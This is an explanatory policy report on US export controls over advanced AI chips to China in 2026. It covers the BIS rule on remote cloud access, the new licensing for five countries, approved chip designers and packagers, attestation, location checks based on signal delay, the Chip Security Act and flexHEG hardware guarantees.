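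By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This number is hard to reconcile with other evidence. It roughly equals the total number of Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May. Nvidia also reported only $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's product family for the quarter that ended in late October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If those sales had covered the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the market price. Some of the chips may have been counted in other quarters' sales, or the estimate may be too high.

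Nvidia then stopped the sales and left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. It could easily afford to, since $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion it earned from data center products that quarter.

US policy may also change. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the administration's licensing, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

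### How far Chinese chips have replaced American ones

Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The later H200 sales recovered little of that business, and James judges that they came too late because Chinese chips already dominated the market. Policy drives the switch to Chinese chips in state-funded data centers, where the guidance excludes foreign chips regardless of quality.

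Chinese chips may not meet the demand despite their high market share. AsiaOne describes Beijing as withholding imports despite demand from Chinese technology firms, and the 3.4 million chips in the US license applications suggest that this demand was large, even if exporters asked for more than they expected to sell. High prices also suggest that demand is unmet. A Chinese university's procurement result in October 2026 listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $60,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). A seller's quote for an eight-chip H200 server was about three times as high as a year earlier. The worldwide memory shortage may explain part of the increase, but buyers with an equally good Chinese alternative would have little reason to pay so much for a chip released in 2023.

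In a November 2026 comparison of the largest sites, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Its separate estimates for the two sites imply closer to 5%. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less computation for the same power.

Beijing is therefore accepting slower growth in computing power in exchange for less dependence on the United States. The 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August amount to about a quarter of Horinger's capacity, so admitting even half of the approved chips would have made a large difference. The slower growth mostly hurts Chinese AI companies, while Huawei and Cambricon gain customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The harm should lessen as Huawei narrows the gap in memory.

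## The November 2026 US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

While H200s piled up in Hong Kong, Chinese companies could still rent American AI chips, including models BIS would not let them buy, from data centers in other countries. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Since November 19, 2026, large rentals to Chinese companies have required a license, and cloud providers around the world have had to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

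### Why renting was allowed

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. When a company in Shanghai rents an H100 in Kuala Lumpur, the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results of its computations. BIS used similar reasoning in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed its position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. BIS likewise allowed foreign users to run a program on an American server as long as they couldn't download it or receive any of its code.

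The opinion came 13 years before the first broad controls on AI chips, and those controls made it much more important. For a company that wants to train a model, renting chips is a close substitute for owning them. The provider can cut off the service, but once training ends, the customer can send the model's weights home and run them on whatever chips it has there.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

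A Chinese company could also try to buy chips through a subsidiary in a country where the chips needed no license. To prevent this, BIS began requiring a license in November 2023 for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer was located. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the more powerful chips, into its new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement still applied to those chips.

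BIS settled the matter a year later, on May 31, 2026, when it published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirms that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. An exporter that had sold chips without a license to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore during that year had therefore probably broken the law. The guidance refers such companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations. BIS was more lenient toward the data centers, telling genuine operators that "until further notice" they didn't have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance.

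The guidance did not restrict renting chips. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a license to buy H100s but could rent them without one from a Singaporean company.

### How the new rule works

BIS closed most of this gap by adding section 744.24 to its regulations through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule refers to "super intelligence" chips where earlier rules referred to AI chips, because an executive order changed the government's terminology. In its press release, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with ordering and drafting the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation.

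Under the rule, anyone who sends the chips to a data center, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they know that the data center will give Chinese companies access to a significant amount of computing power. The rule doesn't declare that renting is an export, but renting can still require a license because BIS already defined a transfer within a country to include a change in how someone uses an item, even if the item doesn't move. So an operator that bought its chips to serve Japanese banks needs a license before it rents a large share of them to a Chinese company.

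BIS's regulations define "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly and to look for owners in D:5 countries or Macau, including those who own the customer through intermediate companies.

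A significant amount means more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the TPP of the individual chips added together. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to cross the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it takes 334, or less than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

A cluster of 757 H100s is small by current standards. At its rated peak, it would take about 76 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than six months at 40% of that speed. The limit is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries own without a license. A low limit makes more sense if the aim is to restrict running models as well as training them, since a few hundred chips can serve a capable model to many users. BIS gives both aims, and lists cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation among the uses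 that worry it.

The rule covers any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau, so a customer with an address elsewhere can still count as Chinese. It also covers indirect access, so an operator can't avoid the rule by renting its chips to a local cloud company that then rents them to a Chinese one.

BIS was less clear about how to count several Chinese customers. The rule's summary refers to data centers that supply "companies" from D:5 countries, while its background section refers to "an entity". Ten customers with 100 H100s each are over the limit if operators have to add their Chinese customers together, but none is close to it if each counts separately. The word "aggregate" doesn't resolve this, because it could refer only to adding up chips. A cautious operator would add the customers together until BIS clarifies the rule.

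The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a lot to companies such as ByteDance, which runs very large recommender systems and also develops language models.

Officials will review license applications case by case. A Chinese company that wants to own a data center outside China still faces a presumption of denial, so BIS now treats renting more leniently than owning. This may be because an independent operator can keep records and cut off a customer.

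### An operator with two sites

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a Japanese cloud company has data centers in Tokyo and Osaka, and its only Chinese customer is the Japanese subsidiary of a video company in Beijing. Whether the customer's chips put the operator over the limit depends on their number and type, and on how the operator runs its network:

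| Chips rented in Tokyo | Chips rented in Osaka | Are the sites linked? | TPP that counts | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 H100s | 300 H100s | Yes | 11.1 million | No |
| 500 H100s | 300 H100s | Yes | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 500 H100s | 300 H100s | No | 7.9 million and 4.7 million, separately | No |
| 400 H100s | 300 B200s | Yes | 17.1 million | Yes |

The customer starts with the 700 H100s in the first row, for which the operator needs no license. The customer then asks for another 100 in Tokyo. If the operator has to buy these chips and tells its supplier who they are for, the supplier needs a license to ship them. If the operator already has 100 idle H100s, no chips cross a border, but the operator needs a license before renting them out. Replacing old chips can also create a need for a license, as in the last row, where the customer has the same number of chips as in the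 first.

If the customer had already been renting 800 H100s when BIS published the rule, the operator would have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Applying by that date is not enough, and BIS has been slow to process applications. BIS is also accepting comments on the rule until January 19, so operators may have to comply before it answers their questions. BIS warns that an operator that continues without a license may "face future export restrictions". Like the loss of VEU status, that threat matters mainly to a company that still needs more chips.

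The operator has other ways to comply. It could persuade the customer to give up 43 chips or separate the two networks. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping Chinese customers on separate equipment. The customer could also rent 700 H100s from the Japanese company and 700 from an unrelated competitor. Neither provider would cross the threshold or necessarily know about the other. To stop this, BIS or some other body would have to combine the providers' records, as financial authorities do with banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

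The rule also covers servers made outside the United States. BIS's usual *de minimis* rules exempt a foreign product from US control if American parts make up a small enough share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption doesn't apply here, so a controlled American chip remains controlled inside a foreign-made server.

The firm also warns that BIS made "contestable" statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center projects with remote Chinese customers. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore have to defend past deals as well as future ones.

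### Licenses for five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. It applies to local companies even if they have no Chinese customers. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

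BIS says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gives no country-specific evidence and doesn't show that new licenses would work better than enforcing the existing controls. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company building a large data center in Malaysia, of violating the controls on Nvidia's chips. This is the best-known suspected case, but BIS doesn't cite it as a reason for the rule, and it wouldn't explain the choice of Brazil.

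Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter or other party making the transfer files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore expand a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. Section 744.24 applies to either company if it wants to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company.

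The exemption uses a company's nationality in place of a certificate. BIS assumes that American companies are less likely to divert chips. There is some basis for this, because American courts can reach them and they have more to lose. But a Malaysian company can't earn the same treatment through better security or stricter customer checks. If licenses are slow, customers in the five countries will move toward American clouds, and more of the region's computing power will belong to companies that the US government can regulate.

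Singapore's government responded by calling the country a "trusted international business hub" and saying it did not condone companies that use their links to Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Two days after BIS released the rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use their chips (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

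Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said that the country was seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng (2026), in *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). She was in effect asking for certification, which would let a company prove that it can be trusted and then receive chips without a license for each order. BIS designed its data center program for this purpose in 2024, but nobody outside the agency can be sure that it still exists.

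Local cloud companies and their investors have the most to lose. The rule could "snuff out" Southeast Asia's data center boom, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). That would happen only if BIS refused many licenses or took very long to grant them. American companies can still build in the region, though those that counted on large Chinese tenants will have to replace them.

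Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the export control system, but the rule sets no standard that a country could meet to have the license requirement removed. BIS included Malaysia even though its trade ministry had begun requiring permits in July 2025 for anyone sending American AI chips out of the country.

### How a cloud provider can check its customers

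A cloud provider can run the same kind of know-your-customer (KYC) checks as a bank. It can compare a customer's registration documents with public records, trace its shareholders up to the ultimate parent, check that the company paying the bill is the one that signed the contract, and look at where its users log in from. None of these checks is conclusive alone. For example, a user in Shenzhen can appear to be in Singapore by routing traffic through a server there. But a startup that claims to be Singaporean should arouse suspicion if it has a Chinese payer and no local staff.

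*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, proposed four roles for cloud providers in regulating AI. Providers would secure their customers' models and their own infrastructure against theft. They would also keep records of who used large amounts of computing power, verify what customers told them, and enforce the rules by limiting or cutting off service.

The November rule relies on the last three of these roles. A provider has to know each large customer's parent company and how many chips the customer uses, and it must refuse service above the threshold without a license. The provider already knows the number of chips because it bills for them. Identifying the parent company takes investigation, but nobody has to look at what the customer is computing.

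Heim and colleagues found that providers could learn some things about a customer's work from information they mostly already collect. The number of chips and the hours of use give a fair estimate of the total computation. Patterns such as the traffic between chips help distinguish training from inference. Finding out more, such as what a model is for or what data the customer trained it on, would require access to the customer's code or data. Customers have good commercial reasons to refuse this access, and many providers design their systems so that their own staff don't have it.

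This limit affects the recommender exemption. The operator of our two Japanese sites needs no license for 800 H100s if the video company uses them only to recommend videos, but the same chips can train a language model overnight. Some recommender systems have distinctive patterns of memory use because they store large tables of users and products. Newer ones often use the same kind of neural network as language models, which makes the two harder to tell apart from outside. A provider will probably ask the customer for a written statement and investigate only if something looks wrong.

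Changes since 2024 have made verification harder in some ways. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and learn from the results, so a training run can include long periods that look like inference. Splitting a run among distant data centers has also become more practical. Encrypted computing on AI chips hides a customer's work even from the owner of the machine. But the same technology can produce signed evidence of what software a chip is running, which might one day let a customer prove it is running a recommender system without revealing the code. G42 has promised to monitor individual workloads in Abu Dhabi, though it hasn't shown outsiders how this works.

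The legal incentives have changed more than the technology. When Heim and colleagues wrote their paper, a foreign provider that didn't ask who owned its customers usually risked nothing under US export law, but it can now lose its supply of chips. BIS took an earlier step in this direction with its January 2026 rule on the H200, but that rule relies on Chinese buyers to screen their own remote customers. Under the November rule, the provider does the screening, and it is usually independent of the Chinese customer.

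### Clouds inside the United States

Section 744.24 appears not to cover data centers in the United States. BIS describes it as a restriction on "overseas data centers", and a chip that Nvidia sells to a data center in Virginia is never exported. A Chinese company that can't rent 800 H100s in Tokyo without a license may therefore still be able to rent them in Virginia. The risk is smaller there because US authorities can inspect the data center and order it to stop renting to the company, but they first have to know about the customer.

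The Commerce Department tried to deal with this in January 2024 by proposing that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer, including the people who ultimately own it. Providers would have certified their procedures to the department each year, and would have reported foreign customers training large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The identity checks would have applied to rentals of any size, from a student renting one small server to a company renting thousands of chips.

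The department never finished the rule under President Biden. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI, one of the two orders on which the rule was based. The other order, on malicious cyber activity, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term, remained in force, so the department kept a legal basis for the identity checks. The proposal appears to have stalled since then.

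Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the main export control law so that BIS could regulate remote access to the hardware as well as shipments and transfers of it. The House passed a version in September 2024, which expired without a Senate vote, and another in January 2026. The second version appears to be waiting in the Senate, and will expire if the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

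The November rule has made the bill less urgent, since BIS can now restrict most of the rentals that worried the bill's supporters. The bill would still be useful because it would let BIS require a license for a rental wherever the chips are, without having to treat a new customer as a "transfer" of a machine that hasn't moved. An explicit law would also be harder for a later administration to undo than an interim rule or a reinterpretation of an old opinion.

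### Hidden owners, privacy law and enforcement

A provider can't apply the parent-company test if it can't identify the parent, and shell companies, nominee shareholders and private investment funds can all hide who controls a business. BIS acknowledged this problem in 2025, when it extended restrictions on listed companies to businesses in which they owned at least a half share and warned exporters about "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data", as quoted by Kharon, a company that sells such data.

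Some cases would be hard even with perfect ownership records. A company founded in China can move its headquarters to Singapore and keep its engineers in Beijing. If the move is genuine, the company may fall outside the headquarters test, although BIS would expect the provider to notice any remaining Chinese control. A company with many small shareholders may have no parent company.

The threshold makes the job more manageable. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year. Few customers spend that much, and a provider can afford to investigate those that do, since it would probably check whether they could pay anyway. This works well when a Chinese company rents openly through a subsidiary, but less well when it sets up several front companies that each rent a few hundred chips from a different provider, because no provider sees a rental large enough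 to prompt a close look.

Privacy and data security laws could complicate the checks. Under the EU's data protection rules, a company needs a legal basis to collect information about people, and a duty under foreign law doesn't count as a legal obligation. A provider in Frankfurt that collects the names of a customer's shareholders for BIS would need another basis, such as its legitimate interest in keeping its supply of chips. Sending those names to Washington would also raise the question of whether EU rules allow the transfer. China's Data Security Law prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without the Chinese government's permission, which could prevent a customer from answering a provider's questions.

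These conflicts are real but fairly narrow. European privacy law mostly doesn't protect facts about a business, such as where its headquarters are and how many chips it rents. Banks in Europe already collect ownership information under European law. A provider could also check the shareholders itself and give BIS only the name of the parent company. If a customer says Chinese law prevents it from naming its parent, the provider can infer that the parent is probably Chinese, which is most of what it needs to know.

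Enforcement is the more serious weakness. BIS's inspectors would have to cover data centers around the world, and even with a larger budget they can visit only a small share of them. BIS will have to depend on reports from exporters, tips from employees or competitors, and license applications, which honest operators are the most likely to submit.

BIS has tried to compensate by giving others a reason to enforce the rule. A chip supplier that ignores warning signs risks penalties, an operator risks losing its next delivery, and a government that ignores violations risks new restrictions on its whole country. This should work best in places like Singapore, which has capable regulators and has offered to help. It will probably work worst with a small operator that has already filled its building with chips and has a Chinese customer willing to pay extra.

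## Certifying the chip itself: approved makers, location checks and attestation

Evidence from the chip itself would be harder to falsify than the operators' reports that BIS mostly relies on. BIS already approves some of the companies that design and package chips, and Congress is close to requiring a way to detect smuggling of exported chips. Researchers have also designed hardware that could prove compliance with more detailed rules, but most of it has not been built.

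### Approved designers and packaging companies

Nvidia and many other chip designers have no factories, so they send their designs to a foundry such as TSMC, which makes the silicon. A packaging company then mounts the silicon, often next to memory, in the housing that connects it to a circuit board. The foundry and the packager have to know whether a chip is a controlled AI chip before they ship it, but the designer knows the chip's performance best and may lie about it.

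BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries struggled to catch such lies. A contract may forbid a foundry to study the design files, and even with the files it may be unable to work out how fast the chip will be. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance threshold. A designer could order harmless-looking silicon from a foundry and have a packaging company turn it into a more powerful chip.

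The January 2025 rule therefore shifted the burden of proof. According to the law firm WSGR, foundries and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip if it is made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process, or has transistors that aren't flat. A foundry knows its own process without asking the customer. But the presumption covers many processors for phones, laptops and cars. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, these chips would have needed a license for every destination. BIS has dropped that rule, so the presumption now matters for the countries where AI chips still need a license.

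Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

- Trusted designer: a designer that BIS has approved or authorized states that the chip is below the performance threshold.
- Foundry's count: the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and verifies the number of transistors.
- Packager's count: an approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors in the finished chip.

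The transistor limit is normally 30 billion, compared with 80 billion in an H100, according to the South Korean journalist 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

BIS published two lists with the rule. The first has 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Taiwan's MediaTek and Japan's Sony, along with less obvious ones such as Boeing and the payments company Block. The second has 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung and the American company Amkor.

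US agencies vetted these first companies on their own initiative. They looked at each company's compliance with export controls, ownership, headquarters location and volume of chip trade. They also considered whether it had a long history of buying advanced chips, which favors established companies.

A company that wants to join has to disclose its owners and explain how it keeps records. Its request goes to the End-User Review Committee, which follows the same procedure as for validated end users. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country can't apply.

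Approval lets a foundry rely on what the designer says about a chip, so these lists certify that companies are honest, not how well their chips perform. BIS does not require a laboratory test of these chips, although it does for H200s going to China.

"Authorized" designers have a temporary version of this status. They must have no Chinese parent company and be headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of US allies and partners. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry sends to BIS every quarter along with the number of chips it sold them. The foundry must fill in a questionnaire on warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much.

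BIS originally planned to tighten the conditions in April 2026, so that only designers that had applied for approval could remain authorized. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. BIS estimated that the extension would bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. An applicant keeps its authorized status for 180 days after applying, so a designer that applies on the last day will lose it on June 29, 2027, if BIS hasn't decided by then.

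### How BIS narrowed the alternatives

The November 2026 rule on remote access also closed both transistor-counting routes to many designers. 이 explains that foundries and packagers can no longer use these routes for a designer that is located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. The same restriction covers the five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, that the rule brought under license requirements. BIS wrote that the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

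Suppose a Malaysian startup designs a car processor with 8 billion transistors, a tenth as many as an H100, and Samsung makes it on an advanced process. Before November, Samsung could package the chip, count the transistors and ship it to Malaysia without a license. Now Samsung must treat the processor as an AI chip unless the startup gets onto the approved list. The startup can't get authorized status, because Malaysia is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5.

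According to 이, BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in Southeast Asia that order AI chips in pieces, each with too few transistors to attract attention. BIS had reason to distrust the transistor count, because it can be accurate for each piece without showing who is behind the order. However, a foundry can check a count in an afternoon, while a committee may take months to decide whether to add a designer to the approved list. The change mainly hurts smaller designers, which had been the main users of the counting routes.

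The packaging list shows that judging companies by country is awkward. It includes KESM of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil, so BIS accepts their statements about other companies' chips even though it treats both countries as unusually risky destinations.

### How attestation works

Approving the designer helps to establish what a chip is when it leaves the factory. Attestation can provide evidence later, because the chip itself signs a statement about its identity and software. It usually works as follows:

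1. During manufacture, the maker fixes a secret key permanently in the chip. The maker also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware carries the maker's signature. It also calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
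3. The verifier, for example a regulator or a customer, sends the chip a random number as a challenge.
4. The chip puts the random number and the fingerprints into a report and signs it with its secret key.
5. The verifier checks that the certificate came from the maker and is still valid, that the signature matches, and that the report contains the right random number. It then compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.

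The random number prevents replay, in which an operator records one accurate report, changes the software and then sends the old report whenever somebody asks for a new one.

Nvidia has sold chips with these functions since the H100. Ansari describes keys fused into the chip at manufacture, firmware that the chip checks at start-up, and signed reports that a protected area of the server's main processor verifies.

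BIS could use attestation to take inventory. If a data center has received 10,000 chips, they should respond to the challenge using 10,000 different keys. An inspector could use missing keys to decide where to look, but a missing key would not prove smuggling, since chips break and operators switch them off for repairs. The maker could also revoke the certificate of a stolen chip, which would keep working but fail every later check.

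### What confidential computing adds

Ordinary attestation covers the chip's own firmware, so it provides no information about the model a customer is training. Confidential computing goes further by running the customer's program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypting the data whenever it leaves. Even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change the data. A hospital, for example, can demand an attestation report and send its data only if the report is correct.

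A regulator could use the same protection to check that a training run stayed below a limit without seeing the model, the code or the data. It could agree with the developer on a small program that measures the run, for instance by adding up the operations. The chip would then sign the total and the program's fingerprint.

Ansari says this kind of check still needs research. One reason is that the work Ansari cites describes protected computing on a single AI chip, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Nvidia had said it planned to support multiple chips in a later generation.

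The verifier also has to trust several companies. Nvidia creates the keys, signs the firmware and issues the certificates, so it could in principle vouch for a false report. Another company often makes the main processor that checks the result. Someone has to decide which software fingerprints are acceptable. BIS can accept this because Nvidia is subject to US law, but a Chinese regulator probably can't.

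Researchers have defeated such protections when they had physical access to the hardware. This seriously limits their use in export controls, because the owner BIS wants to check keeps the machines in its own building. Nvidia designed the H100's security features mainly to protect cloud customers from one another and from the operator's software.

Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. To deter a commercial smuggler, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A government with a specialized laboratory could break into individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive and might leave traces that inspectors could find. The argument is weaker for a flaw in the design or firmware, because an attacker who finds one may be able to exploit it on every chip of that model.

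### Locating a chip by signal delay

A verifier can also use the challenge to estimate where a chip is, by measuring how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometers for an ordinary internet connection.

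| Round-trip time | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Greatest distance in optical fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 50 milliseconds | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |

Suppose an operator says that its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 10 milliseconds. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, too far for a reply that fast, so the chip can't be there or in mainland China. But it could be in Jakarta, about 900 kilometers away, so the test doesn't prove that the chip is in Johor.

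If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the result depends on which signal speed the verifier assumes. A signal in fiber could not travel to Hong Kong and back in that time, but one moving at the speed of light could, and radio links are nearly that fast. A cautious verifier would assume the speed of light and treat the result as inconclusive.

Cheating is difficult because an operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. A smuggler could put an ordinary computer in Johor to receive the challenge, but that computer would still have to forward it to the chip in China and wait for the signature. This works only if the smuggler can copy the secret key from the chip to the computer in Johor, so location checks are only as secure as the attestation they rely on.

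Honest operators can also fail the location check, because cables rarely follow a straight line, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A slow reply means only that the verifier needs a server closer to the chip, or several servers in different directions.

Ansari reports an estimate that several dozen servers around the world would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. That seems cheap for monitoring goods worth many billions of dollars. But distance from a border matters more than the number of servers. If a legitimate data center is 100 kilometers from a forbidden country, even a server right beside the data center would have to receive a reply within two-thirds of a millisecond to rule out a move across the border.

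Signal delay also can't show who owns the chip or who is using it. If a Chinese company rented chips in Johor through a front company, the chips would pass every location check. Location checks therefore help enforce limits on shipping chips but not the November rule on renting them.

Nvidia confirmed to Reuters in December 2025 that it had built location software based on signal delay. Customers would choose whether to install it, and it would work first on the company's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Nvidia expected it to be about as accurate as other internet-based location services and said it couldn't be used to control or shut down a chip. Operators could use such software to track their own chips or reassure BIS, but it can catch diversion only if a seller or a government makes it compulsory, because smugglers wouldn't choose to install it.

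### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

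The bill would let the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, the options include facility inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip that reveal its location. Attestation here means a company's written statement, not cryptographic attestation. The law could therefore create a worldwide system of automatic checks or only require operators to sign a new form.

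Rehman objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" inspections. If operators know when inspectors are coming, they can bring chips back for the day or remove equipment they want to hide. This is a good argument for surprise visits, but the bill doesn't rule them out. The committee's text gives periodic audits as one example of a mechanism, so the department could probably require unannounced ones.

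The feasibility of location signals may matter more. The department could require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". If the department found the techniques infeasible, it would have to rely on inspections or paperwork instead.

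Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. Foster supports the bill, but his account fits with Nvidia's own location software and with Ansari's view that software checks need engineering rather than new science.

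The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators included the act in the text they released on December 8. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the text would go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

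If the final law keeps the committee's one-year deadline, the requirement will begin by about the end of 2027 and apply to chips that companies export or transfer after that. A chip already in a foreign data center would need no mechanism until it changed hands, so most of the many chips that companies have sold since 2022 would remain outside the system.

### Chips that prove compliance

A regulator might want to know facts about a training run that are more complex than a chip's location. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG that would let a developer prove its chips followed agreed rules without revealing what the chips computed.

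The design has two main parts. A "guarantee processor" monitors what the AI chip does and checks it against the rules. A secure enclosure surrounds the hardware and either shows signs of tampering or permanently disables the chip if somebody breaks in. In the strongest version, all data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on the AI chip's own reports.

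Suppose a developer promises not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. The guarantee processors on thousands of chips would record each chip's contribution to the run and exchange these records over encrypted connections, so that nobody could hide part of the run or count it twice. They would then sign a statement that the total was within the limit. An auditor would see the statement but not the model. For a promise about future training, the processors would also need to be able to stop a run when it reached the limit.

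The name includes "flexible" because the rules can change. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it. These parties could be a regulator and the chip's manufacturer for a domestic law, or several governments for an agreement between rival states. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design so that outsiders could check it for backdoors.

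They suggest that developers might ordinarily tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2%, or 5% if a regulation required it. Time is a bigger problem than cost. They estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to build the system into its chips, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer had started when the paper appeared in April 2025, the transition would therefore end between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies completed the biggest data centers.

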